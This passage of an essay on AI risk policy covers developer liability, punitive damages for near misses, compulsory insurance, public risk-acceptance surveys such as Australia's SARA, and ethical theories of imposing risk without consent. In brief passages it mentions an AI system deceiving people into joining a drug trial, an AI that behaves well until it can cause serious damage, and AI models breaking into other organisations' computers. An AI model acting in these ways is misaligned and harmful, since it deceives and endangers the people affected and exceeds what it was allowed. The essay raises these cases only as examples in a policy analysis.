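| $100 trillion | 0.1% | 2% |

The developer keeps a tenth of the gain, so its incentives match society's when it also bears a tenth of the loss, which here means a loss of $5 trillion. It is too cautious about releasing when the potential loss is smaller, and too willing when it is larger. At $1 trillion, it holds back models that society would want released, but also refuses the $0.7 billion of safety work that society would want done. With no liability and no other penalty for failure, it would release the model whatever the risk.

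Developers face other penalties. An accident that costs the public $1 billion might reduce a company's value by $50 billion if customers leave, and talented staff can resign if they think their employer is reckless. These pressures are strongest when the victims are customers. Trout notes that buyers will pay more for safety that protects them, and that competition for buyers can lead companies to spend too much on it. Bystanders are not buyers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. A disaster at one company could also discredit the whole industry, and the company that caused it would bear only some of that damage. Managers who stay in a job for only a few years have little personal reason to prevent an accident that will probably not happen while they are there.

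The argument that developers are too cautious is therefore fairly strong for everyday errors, which are frequent, visible and cheap enough for companies to pay for, but it is weak for the rarest and largest disasters, where the possible loss far exceeds the company's worth.

### Strict liability

Under current US law, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove negligence. The law professor Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this to a road accident. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, it would ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but probably not whether the developer should have released the model at all. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the person responsible pays for the harm however careful they were. Developers would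 then have a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

Insolvency is the main obstacle, but Weil acknowledges others. A company that publishes its methods may help rivals catch up and pressure the leading developers to release too hastily, but nobody could sue it for the resulting accident. Judgments are hard to enforce against a foreign company with no local assets, and governments are often immune from lawsuits. Liability also gives a developer too little reason to do safety research whose benefits go largely to its competitors.

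Little direct evidence exists on whether liability changes what AI companies do, so the debate relies on evidence from other industries. Trout reports mixed findings on liability for defective products, which sometimes has little or no effect on safety, perhaps because customers already reward safe products. Studies of environmental liability are more encouraging, and they are probably a better guide to AI catastrophes because the victims are mostly third parties. Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should become the main instrument of AI policy, disagreeing with three other scholars who would use it mostly to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

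### Punitive damages for near misses

Because a catastrophe could leave a company insolvent, Weil proposes making it pay for part of the risk beforehand. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives people into joining, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The company can pay for this harm, but the incident also shows that it was willing to deploy a system that deceives people, and a more capable one might have done far worse. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that larger risk.

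In the $1 trillion example, the company could pay for only half of the disaster, leaving $500 billion uncollected. If ten near misses occur for every disaster, courts could recover that amount by adding $50 billion in punitive damages for each near miss. If the safety work prevents near misses in the same proportion as disasters, it saves the company $0.5 billion in expected punitive damages on top of the original $0.5 billion. The total saving of $1 billion gives the company reason to spend the $0.7 billion.

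This depends on near misses being common. With a thousand near misses for every disaster, the extra damages would be $0.5 billion each. With one near miss for every two disasters, they would be $1 trillion each, which would again bankrupt the company. An AI system that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious damage might cause no near misses before a disaster.

The law is a further obstacle because US courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent exists for basing them on harm that never happened, as Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Change would probably require legislation, and courts would then have to estimate the size of a catastrophe that didn't occur. Weil also concedes that companies might learn to eliminate the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. The formula would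 therefore have to give most weight to incidents whose prevention also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance turns a possible loss into a premium that the company pays every year. If the insurer charges careful companies less, even a company with few assets has a reason to be careful. The argument for making insurance compulsory is that companies with few assets seldom buy enough cover voluntarily. If a company with $30,000 faces a possible $100,000 claim, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that it would never have borne itself.

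Compulsory insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer can't tell how careful it is. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover. Its own money is no longer at stake, so it may cut back on inspections and training that it would have paid for without insurance. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory cover may also shut out companies with few assets. A rule that companies must own a minimum amount before they can operate may do the same.

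The insurance market is also too small for the largest developers. A $20 billion policy would raise the money available after a disaster from $500 billion to $520 billion. The safety work would then save the developer at most about $0.52 billion, which is still less than the work costs. US property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion in total capital, so a single $1 trillion disaster would consume nearly all of it.

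Trout still sees a role for insurers, mainly as a source of inspection and safety research. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves most AI catastrophes uninsured. Trout would require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they jointly own. Each would then have a financial interest in the others' safety, which could reduce the competitive pressure to cut corners, but only if the insurer gets honest information. After cyberattacks, companies and their insurers have sometimes called in lawyers before engineers and concealed the findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts the same for AI.

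### Capped liability and direct regulation

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes it easier for victims of a nuclear accident to recover damages but caps what the operator has to pay. Trout favours similar rules for a narrow set of AI catastrophes, with strict, limited liability placed on the developer alone. Victims would not have to prove fault, and companies would have less to gain from skilled lawyers.

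A cap on liability weakens the incentive to be careful, just as a shortage of assets does. If Congress limited a developer's liability to $20 billion, the safety work in the example would save it only $20 million. Weil therefore rejects the nuclear model for AI and argues that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than to prevent disasters. Nuclear operators also face detailed safety rules, which supply much of the incentive that the cap removes. Weil doubts that regulators could write equivalent rules for frontier AI, because nobody yet knows which precautions would make it safe.

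Shavell considers two remedies that work even when a company can't pay. Criminal penalties can deter executives who have little money at stake, because a prison sentence doesn't depend on the company's assets, though prisons are costly to society. Safety regulation can require a precaution, such as the $0.7 billion of work, as a condition of operating. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a company that complies still doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it may release more models than it should.

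## What levels of risk the public says it would accept

A regulator that sets a risk limit for the people exposed to a technology needs some idea of how much risk they would accept. Researchers can find out by studying the risks that people already live with or by asking them.

The engineer Chauncey Starr took the first approach in 1969, comparing death rates from various activities with estimates of their value. He assumed that accident records reveal how much risk people accept for a given benefit. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists his main conclusions. People accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. The risk they accept also rises with about the third power of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as valuable can be eight times as dangerous. The death rate from disease seems to act as a yardstick for what people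 will tolerate from other causes.

If the first conclusion held for driverless cars, and passengers accepted a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, pedestrians, as third parties, would accept only 1 in 10 million.

Otway and Cohen reworked Starr's data and found the results fragile. His curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so their position on the benefit scale was arbitrary. Without that point, involuntary risk rose with the sixth power of the benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the power of 1.8. Curves with such different slopes cross, so the gap between them is zero at one level of benefit and very large at another. Otway and Cohen agree that choice and control affect what people accept, but they call any fixed ratio between the two kinds of risk speculative.

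Inferring acceptance from behaviour has a more basic problem. Accident records reflect actual risks, but people act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information. Some also have no real alternative. A family that lives beside a chemical plant because the rent is low would appear in such data to have accepted the danger.

### Asking people directly

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), by the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, surveyed members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The respondents generally thought that current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. They saw little relation between an activity's current risk and its benefits. But the level of risk they considered acceptable did rise with the benefits, which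 supports part of Starr's idea.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that two groups of characteristics explained much of how people saw a risk. The first, dread, covers risks that are catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut level. The second, unknown risk, covers dangers that are new, involuntary, delayed or poorly understood. Starr had concentrated on only one of the nine characteristics, whether people choose a risk.

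In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. They told participants that a risk is acceptable when further safety is no longer worth what it would cost, then asked how many times safer each activity should be or how many times riskier it could be. Those who had first rated the risks said on average that motor vehicles should be about 8 times safer and nuclear power 2.5 times safer, while commercial aviation could be about 1.4 times riskier.

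These multiples are hard to take literally. The same participants rated handguns the most dangerous of the 30 items but wanted them only 1.1 times safer, while wanting skiing to be 12 times safer. People's ranking of the risks is more reliable, since it had barely changed in almost 40 years. Dread had become more influential, and lack of choice and control now contributed more to dread.

The list did not include AI, but a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be new, deadly to many people at once, and beyond the control of those exposed. These findings therefore suggest that people would tolerate less of that risk than expected deaths alone would justify.

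Specialists in risk regulation tend to give more weight than the public does to the number of deaths, and less to dread and to whether people chose the risk. *Science, Values, & Risk* describes a common view that the public's perceptions are "emotional, foolish, and irrational". That view doesn't separate factual mistakes from other disagreements. A regulator can ignore the mistaken belief that flying kills more people than driving. But someone who knows the figures and still objects more to a danger that a company imposes on her than to one she chose has made no factual error.

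### The Australian survey on AI

In its 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), the University of Queensland asked 933 Australians how much risk from AI they would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

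An earlier round in 2024 surveyed 1,141 adults from an online panel, with quotas for gender, age and state, and the researchers adjusted the results to match the census. If the 2025 sample was similarly representative, its sampling error is about three percentage points, too small to affect the main findings. The wording of the questions matters more, but Noetel's article summarises the questions without quoting them.

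The answers about delay and the 1% risk are far more cautious than some of the calculations described earlier. In Bostrom's simplest model, an AI that added 20 years to everyone's life would be worth a 33% risk of killing everyone. Half the Australians refused a 1% risk, even though the benefits offered included a solution to climate change. They may dislike gambling with their lives, care about future generations, or doubt that anyone could deliver the benefits.

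Distrust probably plays a part. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Asked what stops people from using AI, 57% mentioned privacy and 32% said they did not trust the companies making it. When they had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% worried about too much regulation. About nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust.

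### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than people expect?

According to Noetel, expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times above the aviation standard, as if five Dreamliners crashed every day. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats the figure. Noetel's inputs are a risk of death of 1 in 30 million per flight, about 150 aviation deaths a year, and forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. He doesn't show the calculation, but he seems to compare expected deaths per year. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, roughly the toll of five crashes a day with 330 people on each plane.

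It is possible to get close to that number from the forecasts. Suppose that a catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people. Suppose also that 0.38 percentage points of the 2% are the chance of extinction, which is the superforecasters' estimate in Growiec and Prettner's list. The expected number of deaths by 2100 is then

1.62% × 800 million + 0.38% × 8 billion ≈ 43 million

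or about 580,000 a year for 75 years. That is about 3,900 times the toll from aviation. Noetel also says that AI experts put the risk 30,000 times higher. The same method gives about 28,000 if those experts expect a 12% chance of catastrophe, including a 3% chance of extinction.

Comparing yearly deaths is at least coherent, because both figures are in the same unit. Dividing the 2% chance by the risk per flight would give 600,000, but that ratio is meaningless because one risk covers a few hours and the other covers 75 years.

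Even so, the ratio depends on how often the people being compared fly. Aviation kills few people partly because much of the world rarely flies. Someone who takes ten flights a year has a 1 in 3 million chance of dying in a crash that year. On the assumptions above, the same person's yearly chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 200 times as high rather than 4,000 times.

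The forecasts matter even more, because the figure for AI comes from opinion rather than from a count, as the 150 deaths do. If the chance of extinction is 0.01%, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, the ratio falls to about 70. To match aviation's toll, the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be about 1 in 700,000. Most published estimates are far higher, so Noetel is probably right that AI falls short of the aviation standard on experts' own estimates, but the multiple of 4,000 is much less certain.

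Respondents also may not have had yearly deaths in mind. Many may have pictured a chatbot, a driverless car or the inspections that airlines undergo. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample wanted aviation-level safety but did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe. A 1% chance of 800 million deaths equals 8 million expected deaths, more than airline accidents would cause in 50,000 years at the present rate. Those respondents may have had a good reason, since the second question offered large benefits in return, but they probably did not treat the aviation standard as a limit on expected deaths. Participants in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study thought flying would still be acceptable if it were somewhat riskier, so a demand for aviation-level safety may describe the safety people hope for rather than the minimum they would tolerate.

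### How patients weigh false alarms

Breast cancer screening offers some of the best evidence on how people weigh false positives against false negatives, because the same woman risks both. The *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a European study in which 1,018 women chose between hypothetical screening results. Over 60% would accept a 20% rate of false positives for a 3% chance of detecting cancer.

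At those rates, screening 100 women produces about 20 false alarms and finds three cancers. By the rule for setting an operating threshold, a woman who accepts this is willing to be called back when her chance of cancer is only about 13%. A developer that tuned its software for overall accuracy would set the threshold at 50%, and the software would miss many cancers that she would want found.

Real screening produces more false alarms per cancer than the survey described, though fewer per woman screened. *The WISDOM Study*, a paper about an American screening trial, gives a false positive rate of about 10% and a cancer rate of about 5 in 1,000. That is about 20 false alarms per cancer, about three times the survey's ratio, so the women who accepted the hypothetical screening might not accept real screening.

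In *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990) interviewed 126 women in Norway who had had a false positive and found that 98% would attend another screening. Eighteen months after the test, 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women whose result had been negative, and 5% called the false positive the worst thing that had ever happened to them. Women may not act as they say they would, since the WISDOM paper reports that a false positive can reduce attendance at later screenings by 37%.

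Women who learn about overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed them, become less keen on screening. According to *The WISDOM Study*, primary care doctors who learn the full risks and benefits are also far less willing to refer women in their forties for screening. Doctors and patients may therefore want different things partly because they know different things, and a survey that explains the trade-off first is a better guide to an operating threshold. Medical device regulators already use some studies of this kind.

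Comparable evidence for AI is scarce. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the public should determine acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and that no major jurisdiction has started this process. Setting these rates is hardest in areas such as emergency response and urgent medical triage, where people used to rely on instinct and no agreed error rate exists.

### How far the answers can guide a threshold

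Zeckhauser and Viscusi note in *Risk Within Reason* that many people cannot readily tell a 1 in 10 million risk from a 1 in 100,000 risk, although the second is 100 times larger. In the invented release example, the break-even probability was 0.1% for society and 0.02% for outsiders. It would be hard to show with a survey which of the two the public preferred, but easier to show that people reject a 1% risk.

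Estimates of the danger also vary with who is asked and how. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the typical member of a Harvard audience put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI at 40–60%, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey said 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they picked from ranges while the researchers wrote in a number. The audience was also asked about AI development that continued "unimpeded".

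Even a simple question about whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits can produce very different results. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), published in February, found that 46% of Australians thought the risks were greater. The Lowy Institute, a think tank, found 64% in March and 65% in its latest survey, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). Opinion is unlikely to have moved 18 points in a few weeks, so differences in wording, answer options or samples probably explain most of the gap.

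The SARA question about delay gave respondents an estimate of the danger, 5%, that many of them may not believe. In a poll of 3,543 people reported in Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), only 25% thought that AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years. The 80% who backed a ten-year delay were therefore saying what they would want if the risk were 5%. A regulator with a separate estimate of the risk can use that answer, but it isn't evidence that the public thinks the risk is that high or feels strongly about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective.

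Many people also use AI despite saying they distrust it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that half of Australians use AI regularly, yet only 36% are willing to trust it, according to a summary by Melbourne Business School. Starr might have concluded that users accept the risk. That inference is reasonable for wrong answers and loss of privacy, because a person can avoid most of both by not using a chatbot. But if she stopped, she would lose its help with her work and still be just as exposed to a catastrophe. Her continued use is therefore very weak evidence of how much catastrophic risk she would accept.

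## Whether people exposed to a risk must agree to it

A survey can show how much risk most people would accept, but some people will refuse whatever the figure. Half of the Australians Noetel surveyed would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe. Even if a majority accepted that risk, it isn't obvious that this would entitle anyone to expose the others to it.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, and they refuse. Häggström compares this with the decision in 2025 by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on whether to release GPT-5. Häggström believed that such releases carried some risk of human extinction, and Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people who would bear it.

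Yet a rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid almost everything. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls the result "a society of stalemates". Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a stranger there will die. If every stranger had a veto, nobody could drive or heat a house with coal.

Under the opposite rule, only total expected harm and benefit matter. Hansson tests it on a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only person able to repair the leak, who will have a 90% chance of dying. Or the manager can release the gas outside, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so under this rule the manager should send in the repairman, whether or not he agrees. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to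 send him in because it would be unfair to him.

A hypothetical AI release shows how the main theories differ. Suppose that releasing a model has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. If nothing goes wrong, medicines developed with it give seven billion people one more year of healthy life. The other billion gain nothing because the medicines never reach them. If people have 40 years left on average, a 0.1% chance of death shortens each person's life expectancy by about 15 days. The seven billion still have a net gain of almost a year each. In total, the release adds about 7 billion expected years of life and takes away 320 million. A rule based only on totals easily allows the release, while a strict right not to be exposed to risk forbids it.

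Hansson doubts that expected totals are a good guide to a risk like this one. If seat belts lower the expected number of road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. The release has an expected toll of 8 million deaths, but it will kill either everyone or no one.

### Paying people for the risk

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why people shouldn't be free to harm one another as long as they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off. One of his answers was that allowing this would make people afraid. Suppose $2,000 would fully compensate you for a broken arm, and someone tells you that he may break yours next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would probably spend the month afraid. If the law allowed this, many people who were never attacked would be afraid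 too, and nobody would compensate them.

Nozick also thought that full compensation divides the gains unfairly. If a company would pay up to $50,000 for permission to do something, and you would accept as little as $10,000, the two of you might negotiate any price in between. A company that acts first and compensates you later pays only $10,000 and keeps the remaining $40,000 of the gain.

Nozick considered three policies for acts that might cause harm: prohibit the act, allow it if the person responsible pays whoever is harmed, or allow it if that person pays everyone exposed to the risk. Paying the victims is impossible in the release example, because the disaster would leave nobody alive to pay or be paid. For ordinary deaths, Nozick suggested that people could sell in advance the right to any compensation owed to their estates, but no one would buy a claim that falls due only when everyone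 is dead.

The remaining option is to pay people before exposing them to the risk. At the usual US figure of $10 million per death, a 0.1% risk of death calls for $10,000 per person. The extra year of life compensates the seven billion people who gain it, but the developer would owe the other billion people $10 trillion, far more than the $500 billion company in the earlier examples could pay. Using a lower figure in poor countries would reduce the total, but the poorest people would then receive the least for the same chance of death.

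Nozick did not claim to know how small a risk must be to avoid violating a person's rights. Hansson explains that a tradition that treats stealing a single pin as a violation of rights has no natural point below which a risk is too small to count. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two possible solutions, a probability threshold and a duty to compensate, and finds serious practical problems with both. It concludes that unless someone can justify a particular threshold, the objection that a right against risk imposition would forbid all ordinary activity seems fatal.

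### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson argues that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. He sees the task as saying when someone may impose a risk anyway.

Hansson's final rule allows a person to be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He considers the whole system because requiring each risk to bring her a greater benefit would forbid driving, since a stranger's car journey is usually of no use to her. If she may drive too, the arrangement as a whole can leave her better off. Similarly, she might live near a factory whose products she never buys, while people elsewhere live near one whose products she does buy. The system must also be equitable because a society could otherwise give all its dangerous work to a lower class whose members live only slightly better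 than they would outside society.

The hypothetical release seems to fail this test, since a billion people bear the risk and get nothing. It might pass if governments guaranteed them the medicines. Even then it would differ from driving, where people mostly endanger each other equally. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and nobody else can impose a comparable risk on them in return.

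The main weakness of the rule is that its result depends on how broadly one defines the system. A developer could say that the excluded billion benefit from modern technology as a whole, of which AI is one part. Almost every system works to their advantage when compared with a life without any modern technology, but they lose 15 days each when the comparison is with the same world without this release. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and says it needs further specification.

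The rule also doesn't require anyone's agreement. It gives each person a claim to fair treatment, so someone who gets a fair share of the benefits can still be exposed to a risk she would have refused.

### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so a million mild headaches can't outweigh one death. They disagree about whether to compare objections to risky acts before or after the outcome is known.

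Suppose a vaccine would save each of a million children from losing the use of a leg but would kill one of them, and nobody can tell which. Before the event (*ex ante*), every child trades a certain disability for a one-in-a-million chance of death, so none has a good objection. After the event (*ex post*), the child who died has a stronger objection to the vaccine than any other child would have to a paralysed leg, so doctors should not have used it.

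Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the *ex ante* view. As *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines it, we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, and a claim's strength depends on how a policy affects the claimant's prospects. In the release example, someone who would get the medicines loses almost a year of expected life if the developer doesn't release the model, while someone who would not get them loses 15 days if it does. The first claim is stronger, so the *ex ante* view allows the release even though a billion people can only lose by it. A stricter variant, which allows a risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off, would forbid it.

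The *ex post* verdict depends on how the view treats harms that will probably never happen. If every possible victim's objection counts in full, the release is wrong, but so is nearly everything else people do. One version of the view therefore discounts an objection by the chance that anyone at all will suffer the harm. The release has a 0.1% chance of killing someone, so the loss of 40 years of life counts as a loss of 15 days, and the developer may go ahead.

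If the release were instead certain to kill one person in every thousand at random, each person's risk would still be 0.1%, and the expected toll would still be 8 million. But it would be certain that some people die, so their objection would count in full, at 40 years against one, and the developer would have to hold back. This version of the *ex post* view is stricter about the certain death of 8 million people than about a gamble with the lives of all 8 billion. Anyone who thinks extinction is especially bad will find that hard to accept.

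| Test | A 0.1% chance that everyone dies | One person in 1,000 certain to die |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | Allows the release | Allows it |
| Strict right against risk | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Payment to everyone at risk | Allows it if the developer can pay | Allows it if the developer can pay |
| Hansson's fair system | Forbids it unless the excluded billion get a fair share | Forbids it unless the excluded billion get a fair share |
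| Contractualism, *ex ante* | Allows it | Allows it |
| Contractualism, *ex post*, with discounted objections | Allows it | Forbids it |

Both forms of contractualism have problems. On the *ex ante* view, a great deal depends on whether anyone knows who the victim will be. If doctors could find out which child the vaccine would kill, her objection would rule it out, although the number of deaths would be the same. Hansson notes that societies do behave this way, spending far more to rescue trapped miners than to prevent the same number of deaths among people nobody can name, but he finds the difference hard to defend. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the *ex ante* view can't explain why the victims of a useful but risky practice should receive compensation.

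The *ex post* view seems to forbid too much. Somebody is certain to die on the roads next year, and that person's objection is stronger than any one driver's interest in driving. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the *ex post* view as tenable but accepts that its supporters need an answer to this problem.

### Substitutes for asking everyone

If a release needed everyone's consent and one person in a million refused, 8,000 people could each block it. Häggström therefore considers informed consent, as doctors use it, a poor fit for projects that affect whole societies. The possible substitutes differ widely in how they treat foreigners, children and future people.

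Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they thought rationally, perhaps without knowing who they would turn out to be. It can cover everybody, including people not yet born, because nobody actually has to be asked. Hansson objects that rational people may follow different rules. Whether they would consent then depends on which rule the philosopher chooses. Someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome would reject the release. Someone who wants the highest expected number of years, and doesn't know whether she will be among the seven billion, would accept it and expect to gain about ten months.

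The answer is even less certain when future people are considered. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could yet live on Earth. By that estimate, a 0.1% risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 10 trillion lives. Häggström now considers such calculations an impractical detour, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

Developers can compensate foreigners if they are willing to pay or a court can force them to. Compensation works less well for children. The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, since each gains the freedom to do the same. Nozick replied that a child who dies from such a risk never gets a comparable benefit. A fund could pay future people for lasting damage such as pollution, but it cannot compensate people who never exist because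 of an extinction. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to risk harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair. Extinction is the clearest case of such harm. But nobody can repair a single death either, so a rule like this needs a further condition to allow driving.

A vote avoids stalemate because the majority binds the minority. Häggström thinks AI companies need collective consent of this kind, from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025 he saw neither condition being met. A majority vote can also be unfair. In the release example, seven billion people would outvote the billion who only stand to lose. An American election would include about 4% of the people at risk. Children have the most years to lose but cannot vote, although their parents may vote with them in mind. Future people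 cannot vote either.

Voters would also have to decide whether to believe the estimate. Hansson points out that, for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. A voter who hears that a model has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone could reasonably ask what that number is based on.

A government can authorise a risk without a special vote, as it does when it licenses a factory. It can demand evidence, attach conditions and withdraw permission later. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a regulator like the US aviation authority that could block or reverse a model's release. A government can also act as a guardian for children and, less reliably, for future people, though its officials answer to present voters.

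A government has much less authority over foreigners than over its own citizens. Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, some physicists on the US project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that three of them studied the problem and judged ignition very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The test went ahead. Scientists now know that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire, but a single government had secretly accepted the risk for every country. A treaty would give other governments a say. But if each had a veto, the stalemate would return.

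Whoever consents on behalf of others would also need to consider the combined risk of successive releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. At 2% per release, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases. Even at 0.1%, a hundred releases carry a total risk of almost 10%.

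### Gambling or surgery

AI companies now face the common complaint that they expose people to risk without their consent. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct.

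The computer scientist Stuart Russell directs a similar complaint at governments. According to Fortune (2026), he said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being was "a total dereliction of duty". This suggests that Russell would accept some risk if governments controlled it properly. Someone who thinks that each person must agree would object even to a risk that a government had licensed.

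The people who run AI companies would die in an extinction along with everyone else, but sharing the risk doesn't excuse them from asking the others exposed to it. A taxi driver also has to ask his passengers before endangering them, even though he is in the car too. Executives and investors also stand to gain money and influence that most of the people they endanger will never have.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and they didn't agree to wait for superintelligence. If a successful launch would prevent nearly all these deaths at once, a 47-day delay would lead to as many deaths as would be expected from a 0.1% chance of killing everyone.

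That is a strong reply to anyone who treats delay as risk-free. But the 47-day figure depends on the benefits arriving immediately. A model that helps researchers find drugs would save few of the people who die in its first year, because the drugs would still need years of trials.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a surgeon asks the patient. Humanity is more like the taxi's passengers, who have different needs. If one of them were having a heart attack and the hospital lay across the bridge, she might want the driver to make the jump while the others did not. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off usually favours an earlier launch.

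He rejects the opposing view that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life, which would give more weight to the young and justify a longer delay. One reason is that old people themselves seem to disagree. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

Many people also see a moral difference between killing someone and failing to save them. On a view like Nozick's, a developer whose model kills people violates their rights. A company that delays deployment wrongs no one on this view, even if people die of diseases that the model might have helped treat, because a disease does not violate anyone's rights. A government ban is harder to defend this way because it forcibly keeps a possible treatment from people who want it.

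Nozick thought that people who benefit from a ban on a risky activity may owe something to those it restricts. If the law forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, for example, that person may have to pay for taxis, even though they might never have hurt anyone. But Nozick thought you owe nothing to someone you stop from playing Russian roulette on you. The choice between Bostrom's comparison and Russell's therefore affects whether a society that halted AI would owe anything to the people who lost out.

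Bostrom's conclusions are more cautious than the comparison with surgery may suggest. He sets aside future generations, and according to a preface to the paper's online version, other important factors would affect the best timing overall. He doesn't claim that his models support any particular policy. As a rough guide, he suggests moving quickly towards the ability to build superintelligence and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. He worries that a badly designed pause could push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. Häggström, who is 58 and so has a personal interest in longer life, replied in 2026 that he finds the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

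Altman makes a more limited argument. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports him saying in October 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people's agency. OpenAI's models had broken into other organisations' computer systems that summer. Altman would not restrict access severely enough to prevent every hack and scam, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. He would accept risks that are bounded and understood, but not catastrophic ones.

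The case for going ahead without consent is much easier to make when catastrophes are excluded, because a bank can repay the victim of a scam and a company can repair its computers after a hack. But the claim that the good will far exceed the bad is about totals, and the agency belongs mainly to users. A pensioner who has never used a chatbot and loses her savings to an AI-written scam has gained little benefit or agency. Under Hansson's rule, she could demand a fairer arrangement, such as a victims' compensation fund paid for by AI companies.

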